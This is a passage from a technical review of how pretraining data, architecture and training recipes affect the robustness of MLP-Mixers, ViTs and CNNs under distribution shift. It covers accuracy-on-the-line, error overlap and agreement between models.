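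Pretraining should therefore help a model extrapolate to kinds of images absent from the fine-tuning data, but it shouldn't remove biases that the fine-tuning data contain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a ViT-B/32 and four artificial shifts. Two shifts introduced no new kinds of image. One broke a link between colour tint and class that held in the training set, and the other changed how often each class appeared. The remaining two shifts gave images an unfamiliar tint or turned them upside down. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to the first two shifts, but substantial effective robustness to the last two.

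The pattern on natural shifts was similar. The team trained a classifier to separate ordinary ImageNet images from shifted ones, then used it to split each shifted test set into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet and images that could not. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped more with the second group. On ImageNetV2, it helped very little with either group, perhaps because these photographs are hard for reasons other than being unfamiliar.

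Better fine-tuning data can correct a bias that remains after pretraining. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so networks that learn to recognise blond hair tend to rely on gender. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on the full dataset barely changed this problem. Fine-tuning the same model on 64 images of women, half of them copies with edited hair colour, gave high accuracy and much better results on the group it classified least accurately. Data can therefore move a model off the line during either pretraining or fine-tuning, but for different reasons.

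Architecture, like pretraining, might influence how a network extrapolates where the training images leave its behaviour undetermined. The theorem doesn't address this, because it compares starting points for a single linear model, not different networks. If architecture does have this influence, the effect of a Mixer's weak prior should be more visible on sketches than on ImageNetV2. This is a conjecture, and the small but consistent deficit of Chen, Hsieh and Gong's Mixers on ImageNetV2 doesn't fit it well.

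### ResNets and ViTs on the same images

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* that architecture matters as well as data. In their view, the linear trend does not hold on some shifts, even among models with the same pretraining data, because newer architectures are unusually robust. One of their examples compares VGG-16, an older CNN, with VOLO-D5, a transformer with a modified form of attention, both trained only on ImageNet-1k. VOLO-D5 scores 15 points higher on ImageNetV2, 30 on ImageNet-Sketch and 51 on ImageNet-A.

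Those gains don't by themselves show that VOLO-D5 is off the line. It is a much better classifier than VGG-16 overall, and among ordinary models too, a large gain in clean accuracy goes with even larger gains on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Feuer and colleagues mostly compare average accuracy on four shifted test sets (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A), without subtracting a baseline.

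Their controlled experiments are more informative. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S/16 from scratch on increasingly large collections of images for the same 100 ImageNet classes. The smallest contains about 120,000 ImageNet images, and the larger ones add photographs from OpenImages (a labelled collection), LAION and YFCC.

These results can be adjusted for clean accuracy using a logit line through seven ResNet-50s that Feuer and colleagues trained on all or part of the smallest collection, some with noisy labels or compressed images. The line has a slope of 0.60, an intercept of −1.40, an $R^2$ of 0.91 and a scatter of about 2 points. The table gives clean accuracy, average shifted accuracy and effective robustness (ER) relative to that line (own calculation).

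| Training images | ResNet-50 clean (%) | ResNet-50 shifted (%) | ResNet-50 ER | ViT-S/16 clean (%) | ViT-S/16 shifted (%) | ViT-S/16 ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 87.0 | 42.4 | −1.3 | 71.3 | 25.6 | −4.3 |
| ImageNet and OpenImages | 90.4 | 51.1 | +2.3 | 78.5 | 32.5 | −2.5 |
| ImageNet and LAION | 90.1 | 57.0 | +8.7 | 78.7 | 37.6 | +2.4 |
| All three and part of YFCC | 90.8 | 65.5 | +15.9 | 82.3 | 46.4 | +8.0 |
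| The same with more YFCC | 92.7 | 70.2 | +16.8 | 87.8 | 57.6 | +12.8 |

The effect of the training images is visible even without the line. Three of the ResNet-50s have clean accuracies between 90.1% and 90.8%, but their shifted accuracies range from 51.1% to 65.5%. These models share an architecture and have nearly the same clean accuracy, so the training data must account for most of that difference.

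Effective robustness rises by about 18 points for the ResNet and 17 for the ViT from the smallest collection to the largest. The two architectures therefore benefit almost equally over the whole range, although the ResNet gains more quickly at first. The ViT stays 3 to 8 points behind the ResNet at every step, so architecture also has an effect here, though a smaller one than data.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The line covers clean accuracies from 62% to 87%, so most of the ResNet values require some extrapolation. Web collections such as LAION contain drawings and other renditions, so two of the four shifted test sets are closer to the larger models' training data. Each entry is a single network, and a three-point gap between architectures is not much larger than the scatter around the line.

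The ViT's weak prior may not explain its deficit. Feuer and colleagues also trained two other transformers on the smallest collection. DeiT-S is 3.6 points below the line, close to the plain ViT, but GC-ViT, which uses a modified form of attention, is 3.0 points above it (own calculation). Two attention-based networks can therefore differ by more than the ResNet and ViT do on the same images. Whether ViTs trail also depends on the test, since they had an advantage on ImageNet-C over other networks trained on the same data.

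After pretraining on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning on the 100 classes, the gap disappears. The ResNet-50 has 92.4% clean accuracy and 49.9% shifted accuracy, and the ViT-S/16 has 92.6% and 50.1%. Their clean accuracies are nearly equal, so comparing their robustness doesn't require a fitted line. The result is good evidence that a CNN and a ViT can be equally robust when they go through the same two stages of training.

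Feuer and colleagues' survey of more than 650 public models suggests the opposite of their experiments with small datasets. Of the 100 models most robust on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 60 are ViTs and 40 are based on convolution, although most of the surveyed models are convolutional. Feuer and colleagues attribute this mainly to newer ViT variants with better attention or pretraining. The survey can't separate the effects of attention and pretraining, and a high rank is weak evidence of what the basic architecture contributes.

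They also observed that architecture affected results on ImageNetV2 more than on the other shifts, while results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were more sensitive to the training data. This agrees with Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that pretraining helps on sketches but hardly at all on ImageNetV2. Whether data or architecture matters more may therefore depend on the test set.

### ImageNet-21k and corrupted images

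In RobustART, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised ViT-B/16's score on ImageNet-C from about 30% to 50.2%, but ResNet-50's only from 41.4% to 42.7%. Gains of about 20 points and 1.3 points look like a strong interaction between architecture and training data on corruptions, which would suggest that a network with a weaker prior benefits far more from extra data.

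The difference in clean accuracy could explain all of it. The ViT started with 66.7% clean accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the ResNet, so it had much more room to improve. On the line through 13 CNNs used earlier for corruptions, the ViT's effective robustness would stay at +2.6 points if pretraining raised its clean accuracy to 78.8%, and the ResNet's would stay at −1.1 if its clean accuracy rose to 77.0% (own calculation). The interaction in effective robustness would then be zero.

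Clean accuracy around that level is plausible for the ViT, since Benz and colleagues measured 81.4% for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. If Tang and colleagues' pretrained ViT were equally accurate on clean images, its ImageNet-C score of 50.2% would be about three points below the CNN line. The raw scores therefore establish an interaction in corrupted accuracy, but not in effective robustness.

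The recipe designed for ViTs improved this ViT more than half as much as pretraining did, without additional images, so pretraining probably helped partly by reducing overfitting. For the same reason, a Mixer trained with the shared RobustART recipe would probably also gain a lot from pretraining.

### What carries over to Mixers

The controlled experiments on data described here used CNNs and transformers, so their conclusions apply to Mixers only by analogy. The analogy is strongest where a CNN and a ViT respond alike, as they did when Feuer and colleagues enlarged the training set. If changing the training images can move both kinds of network by 17 or 18 points, there is little reason to expect token mixing to prevent the effect. The analogy is weaker for the size of the effect, because token mixing overfits more easily than attention and a Mixer may need more data to gain as much.

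Wenzel and colleagues' pretrained Mixer was close to the line after fine-tuning on other tasks, which is some direct evidence. But they didn't vary its pretraining data, so this result isn't enough to determine how much the data contributed.

Tolstikhin and colleagues report clean accuracies that can be used to predict how pretrained Mixers would score if only clean accuracy mattered. On Andreassen and colleagues' ImageNetV2 line, Mixer-B/16 should score 64.5% when trained from scratch and 69.6% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Mixer-L/16 should reach 75.0% after pretraining on JFT-300M. On ImageNet-C, the CNN line predicts that Mixer-B/16 would gain about nine points from ImageNet-21k (own calculations). The extra data count as a source of effective robustness only if a Mixer beats these predictions, not merely its own score without pretraining.

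Such a gain is least likely to appear on ImageNetV2, where no pretrained model exceeded the line by much. A more sensitive test would compare a Mixer with a ResNet and a ViT of similar size, all pretrained on the same images, and measure their accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R throughout fine-tuning. Using all three as image encoders in CLIP models would avoid fine-tuning. If the three had the same effective robustness at the same clean accuracy on every dataset, the Mixer's weak prior would have no detectable effect on how well a network generalizes to new images. If the Mixer needed more images to reach the same effective robustness, its prior would matter mainly by increasing the amount of data required.

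## What equal accuracy shows about the learned solutions

It is tempting to infer what Mixers have learned from how accurate they are. The argument has four steps:

1. A Mixer has a weak prior, so it is free to learn solutions that a CNN's structure rules out.
2. Models that learn different solutions fail differently under distribution shift.
3. Mixers are near the line fitted to other models, so they don't fail differently.
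4. Mixers therefore learn much the same solutions as other models.

Step 1 is true of the architecture, but training also constrains what a network learns. Random crops and flips push CNNs, ViTs and Mixers towards ignoring an object's position and orientation, so what a Mixer learns may be more constrained than its architecture suggests. Step 3 is approximately true, since the two SAM-trained Mixers with clean accuracies similar to the ResNets' were within two points of the ResNet line on all three shifted test sets.

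Steps 2 and 4 are weaker, because "different solution" can mean at least three things:

- Different accuracy under shift: two models have the same clean accuracy, but one classifies more of the shifted images correctly.
- Different images misclassified: the models make equally many mistakes, but on different images.
- Different internal computation: the models reach their answers in different ways, even if the answers are the same.

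### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Effective robustness measures only the first kind of difference. On Andreassen and colleagues' ImageNetV2 line, a model with 76% clean accuracy should have about 64% shifted accuracy. Suppose a Mixer and a ResNet both match this prediction exactly. Let $a$ be their shifted accuracy and $b$ the share of images that both classify correctly. Then exactly one of them is right on $2(a-b)$ of the images. The overlap $b$ can't exceed $a$, and it can't be less than $2a-1$ because the two sets of correctly classified images have to fit into one test set.

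With $a = 0.64$, the two models may be right on exactly the same images, or both may be right on as few as 28% of all images. The share of images on which exactly one model is right can range from 0% to 72%. The table shows both extremes and the case of statistically independent mistakes (own calculation).

| Relation between the mistakes | Both right (%) | Exactly one right (%) | Both wrong (%) | Error consistency |
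|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 64 | 0 | 36 | 1 |
| Independent | 41 | 46 | 13 | 0 |
| As different as possible | 28 | 72 | 0 | −0.56 |

The last column is a standard measure of shared mistakes, which *LAION-C* (2025), a robustness benchmark, uses to compare models with people. It is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. For two models with 64% accuracy, $p_e = 0.64^2 + 0.36^2 = 0.54$.

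Both models have the same effective robustness in every row, because the formula contains only their accuracies. Models with equal accuracy can also differ in which clean images they classify correctly. Two models with 76% accuracy may both be right on as few as 52% of those images.

Even identical mistakes wouldn't show that two models compute their answers in the same way. If every cow in a test set stands on grass and no other animal does, a model that detects grass and a model that detects cows will label the cows identically. Studies of internal computation provide a different kind of evidence. For example, *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) found that the parts of an image sometimes interact differently in the decisions of CNNs and ViTs.

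Mixers near the line cannot depend much more than CNNs on cues that the shift removes, or they would lose more accuracy than CNNs of equal clean accuracy. This applies only to the shift being tested. Benz and colleagues found Mixers more vulnerable to universal attacks, in which a single pattern added to many images makes a network misclassify them. A plot of ImageNetV2 accuracy would not show this weakness.

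Similar results on corrupted images do not guarantee similar results on new photographs. Wenzel and colleagues looked for common factors behind their performance measures and found one that appeared only in the measures on naturally shifted images.

### Nearest neighbours on the same line as neural networks

Classifiers that clearly work differently from neural networks provide a test of step 2. Miller and colleagues included many in their CIFAR-10 experiments: nearest neighbours, random forests, AdaBoost, support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, quadratic discriminant analysis, and random features.

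A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images and gives a new image the label of those with the most similar pixels. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to pixel values. Neither learns layers of visual features as a CNN or a Mixer does.

Yet these methods followed the same line as the neural networks on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, and on CINIC-10 and STL-10, which contain ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of objects. $R^2$ was above 0.99 for all four shifts.

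The ImageNet results are more mixed. Miller and colleagues compared four low-accuracy classical models (a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a linear model and a random-features model) with a line fitted only to standard neural networks. The classical models were fairly close to the line on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but farther from it on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

Falling on the same line is therefore weak evidence that two models compute their answers in the same way. If a nearest-neighbour classifier and a CNN fall on the same line, there is little reason to expect the line to separate a Mixer from a CNN. A Mixer on the line may have learned the same solution as a CNN or a very different one.

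This objection is strongest for weak models. Classical methods that work on raw pixels don't approach the 76% clean accuracy of a good Mixer on ImageNet. Accurate models might have less freedom to work in different ways. If so, the line would be stronger evidence about how they work.

Miller and colleagues also conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, every model trained in the ordinary way on the original data will be within about one percentage point of a common curve. If they are right, the Mixer results are even less informative, because a Mixer's position follows from its ordinary training and is not evidence about token mixing in particular. The small deficit of Chen, Hsieh and Gong's Mixers on ImageNetV2, taken at face value, would slightly violate the conjecture, but it was measured against a line through only twelve ResNets.

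### How shared mistakes can produce a line

The argument would be stronger if only models that make similar mistakes could lie on a line. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, come closest to establishing such a link. They define the dominance probability of two models as the share of images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If it is zero for every pair, each model correctly classifies every image that a less accurate model does.

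Suppose three ordered models have clean accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. On 10% of the images, only the two better models are right, and on another 10%, only the best is. If the shift multiplies both shares by 1.2, the accuracy gaps between neighboring models grow from 10 points to 12, and the three models lie on a straight line when shifted accuracy is plotted against clean accuracy. If it multiplies the first share by 1.38 and the second by 0.69, the gaps become 13.8 and 6.9 points, and the middle model is 3.45 points above the line through the other two.

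These factors are the largest and smallest that Mania and Sra needed to describe the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, apart from small constants. With accuracies $\mu_1 \le \mu_2 \le \mu_3$ and factors between $1-\delta_1$ and $1+\delta_2$, they prove that the middle model's distance $r$ from the line satisfies

$$r \le \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}\cdot\frac{2(\mu_3-\mu_2)(\mu_2-\mu_1)}{\mu_3-\mu_1} + \text{small constants}.$$

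In this example, the bound is 5.5 points including the constants. A line that passes between the points instead of through two of them halves the largest distance.

Real models are fairly close to perfectly ordered. Mania and Sra examined 66 ImageNet models that other researchers had collected by 2019, before the first ViTs and Mixers. Every dominance probability was below 9%, and 76% were below 5%. They calculated that if dominance probabilities are at most 5%, the best line through three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% is within 4.2 points of each model.

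If two equally accurate models have a dominance probability of 9%, each model alone is right on 9% of the clean images, so exactly one is right on 18%. If their mistakes were independent and both had 76% accuracy, exactly one would be right on 36%. Dominance probabilities tended to be higher for models of similar accuracy, so the many values below 5% may not be typical of equally accurate pairs.

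The published bounds also limit how much these models' mistakes can differ on ImageNetV2. If two models have equal clean accuracy, one can be right where the other is wrong on at most 28% of the shifted images (own calculation from the largest dominance probability and the estimated size of the shift). Without the bounds, two models with 64% accuracy could differ in this way on up to 72% of the images. The earlier models therefore shared many more mistakes than their positions on the line required.

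But the theorem shows that models will lie on a line if they make similar mistakes and the shift is limited. The argument about Mixers needs the converse, that models on a line make similar mistakes. Mania and Sra say it is unclear whether real models can lie on a line when the theorem's conditions fail.

A simple model from *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) shows how a line could arise with less overlap. It divides a test set into easy and hard images, and the shift changes their proportions. Suppose every model's error rate is five times as high on hard images as on easy ones, and the share of hard images rises from a quarter to a half. Every model's overall error rate rises by a factor of 1.5. For example, a model with a 12% error rate on easy images and 60% on hard ones has 76% clean accuracy and 64% shifted accuracy.

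This model does not determine which easy or hard images a particular classifier gets wrong. If two such classifiers make independent mistakes within each group, exactly one of them is right on 35% of the shifted images, although both are exactly on the line (own calculation). The 2018 paper presents its model as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but the model is enough to show that classifiers can fall on a line without making nearly identical mistakes.

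Mania and Sra's result is more useful when a model is far from the line, because then either the model makes different mistakes from the others or the shift is larger for the new set of models than it was for the old one. This agrees with Andreassen and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks classified some unusually difficult images correctly while they were above the line. Similar models can easily be one or two points off the line, so the Mixers' small deficit on ImageNetV2 doesn't show that their mistakes are unusual.

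### Agreement on the line

Accuracy does not show which wrong labels a model chooses. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured agreement, the share of images to which two models give the same label, whether right or wrong. They used hundreds of neural networks and more than 20 distribution shifts.

When clean and shifted accuracy followed a tight line, clean and shifted agreement followed one with nearly the same slope and intercept. When accuracy followed no clear line, agreement didn't either. The table gives some of the fits on the probit scale.

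| Shift | Accuracy slope | Agreement slope | Accuracy $R^2$ | Agreement $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Baek and colleagues tested whether the slopes matched by repeatedly fitting both lines to random groups of ten models. Of the six shifts with tight lines in their main comparison, only CIFAR-10.2 had a statistically significant difference in slope.

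The match between the agreement line and the accuracy line fails for other kinds of classifier. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, linear models, kernel support vector machines, nearest neighbours, random forests, random features and AdaBoost all followed the neural networks' accuracy line. But when Baek and colleagues paired models within each family, the agreement line had a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line. Some families still had a strong linear relation between clean and shifted agreement, and the agreement slope for random features was close to the accuracy slope on CIFAR-10.2.

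Measuring agreement can therefore reveal a difference that accuracy alone does not show. If agreement between pairs of Mixers, or between a Mixer and a CNN, did not follow the accuracy line, that would be good evidence that token mixing produces an unusual kind of solution. Baek and colleagues did not test this, since their 49 ImageNet models include no Mixer. But by this report's count, 18 of the 49 use some form of attention, so the pattern is not limited to CNNs.

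A match would be less informative, because it would show only that agreement declines under the shift at the usual rate, not how high it was to begin with. The ImageNetV2 fit predicts 71% agreement on shifted images for two models that agree on 80% of clean ones, and 59% for two that agree on 70% (own calculation). The models in both pairs could all have 76% clean accuracy and 64% shifted accuracy.

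The level of agreement is more informative than the line, because two models that give an image the same label are either both right or both wrong. If two models each have 64% accuracy on the shifted images and agree on 71% of them, both must be right on at least 49%. Without the agreement figure, the lower bound would be 28%.

Recent studies measure agreement between models under shift for other purposes, and their results do not establish how many mistakes a Mixer shares with a CNN. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods of predicting performance on shifted data, reports that agreement-based predictions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with actual performance on ImageNet-R, even though the models' confidence no longer matched their accuracy there. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) covers ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and noisy ImageNet images, but it appears to measure agreement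 between the internal representations of CLIP, a ViT and DINOv2 rather than between their predicted labels.

Comparisons with human errors also suggest, indirectly, that architectures with similar accuracy may differ. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that a ViT's errors on stylised images were closer to people's than a ResNet's were. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), whether CNNs' or ViTs' errors are closer to people's depends on the type of distortion.

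Researchers could measure how much a Mixer's mistakes overlap with a CNN's without training any models. They would need only the predictions of a public Mixer and a CNN of similar clean accuracy on the same shifted images, plus the predictions of two CNNs trained with different random seeds for comparison. If the Mixer and the CNN shared about as many mistakes as the two CNNs did, the Mixer's prior would have little effect on which images it gets wrong. A much lower overlap would show that the prior has a substantial effect, even if all the models were exactly on the line relating clean to shifted accuracy.

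### The case for an effect of priors

Mixers do not perform similarly to other models on every test, which is also evidence against step 3. Morrison and colleagues measured lower corruption errors for all their ViTs than for their Mixers. In the CycleMLP comparison, the Mixer and ResNet-50 were close on average, but the Mixer did much better on some corruptions and much worse on others. An average over corruptions can hide such differences, just as an average over images can. Neither study separates the effect of a weak prior from the effect of training.

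Patch size provides better evidence. It is part of a network's prior because it determines which pixels the network combines before it mixes information between patches. In Chen, Hsieh and Gong's experiments, smaller patches improved accuracy on clean images and new photographs but lowered effective robustness to corruptions. So an architectural choice can matter for one shift and hardly at all for another.

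The evidence doesn't fit well with the common reply that the unusual results come from undertrained Mixers rather than weak priors, at least if "undertrained" is taken literally. On CIFAR-10, shorter training moved models along the line, not off it, and the problem with the Mixers trained without SAM or heavy augmentation was overfitting.

The reply is more convincing if "undertrained" means trained with an unsuitable recipe. Switching from SAM to GSAM moved Mixer-B/16 several points off the ResNet line on corruptions, so a deviation of that size under one recipe is weak evidence about Mixers in general.

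A training recipe can be unsuitable for a model because the model's architectural prior is weak. Mixer-B/16 needed a much larger SAM radius than the ResNets, probably because its structure does less to prevent overfitting. If so, the weak prior and the recipe are both part of the cause. A better recipe then compensates for the weak prior, but this does not show that the prior had no effect.

The reply also does not explain the effect of patch size, which remained after training with SAM and also appeared in ViTs. To find out whether the effect in Mixers comes from how patches group pixels or from the additional token-mixing weights, researchers would have to vary the patch size while keeping the number of weights fixed, and tune the training recipe for each model.
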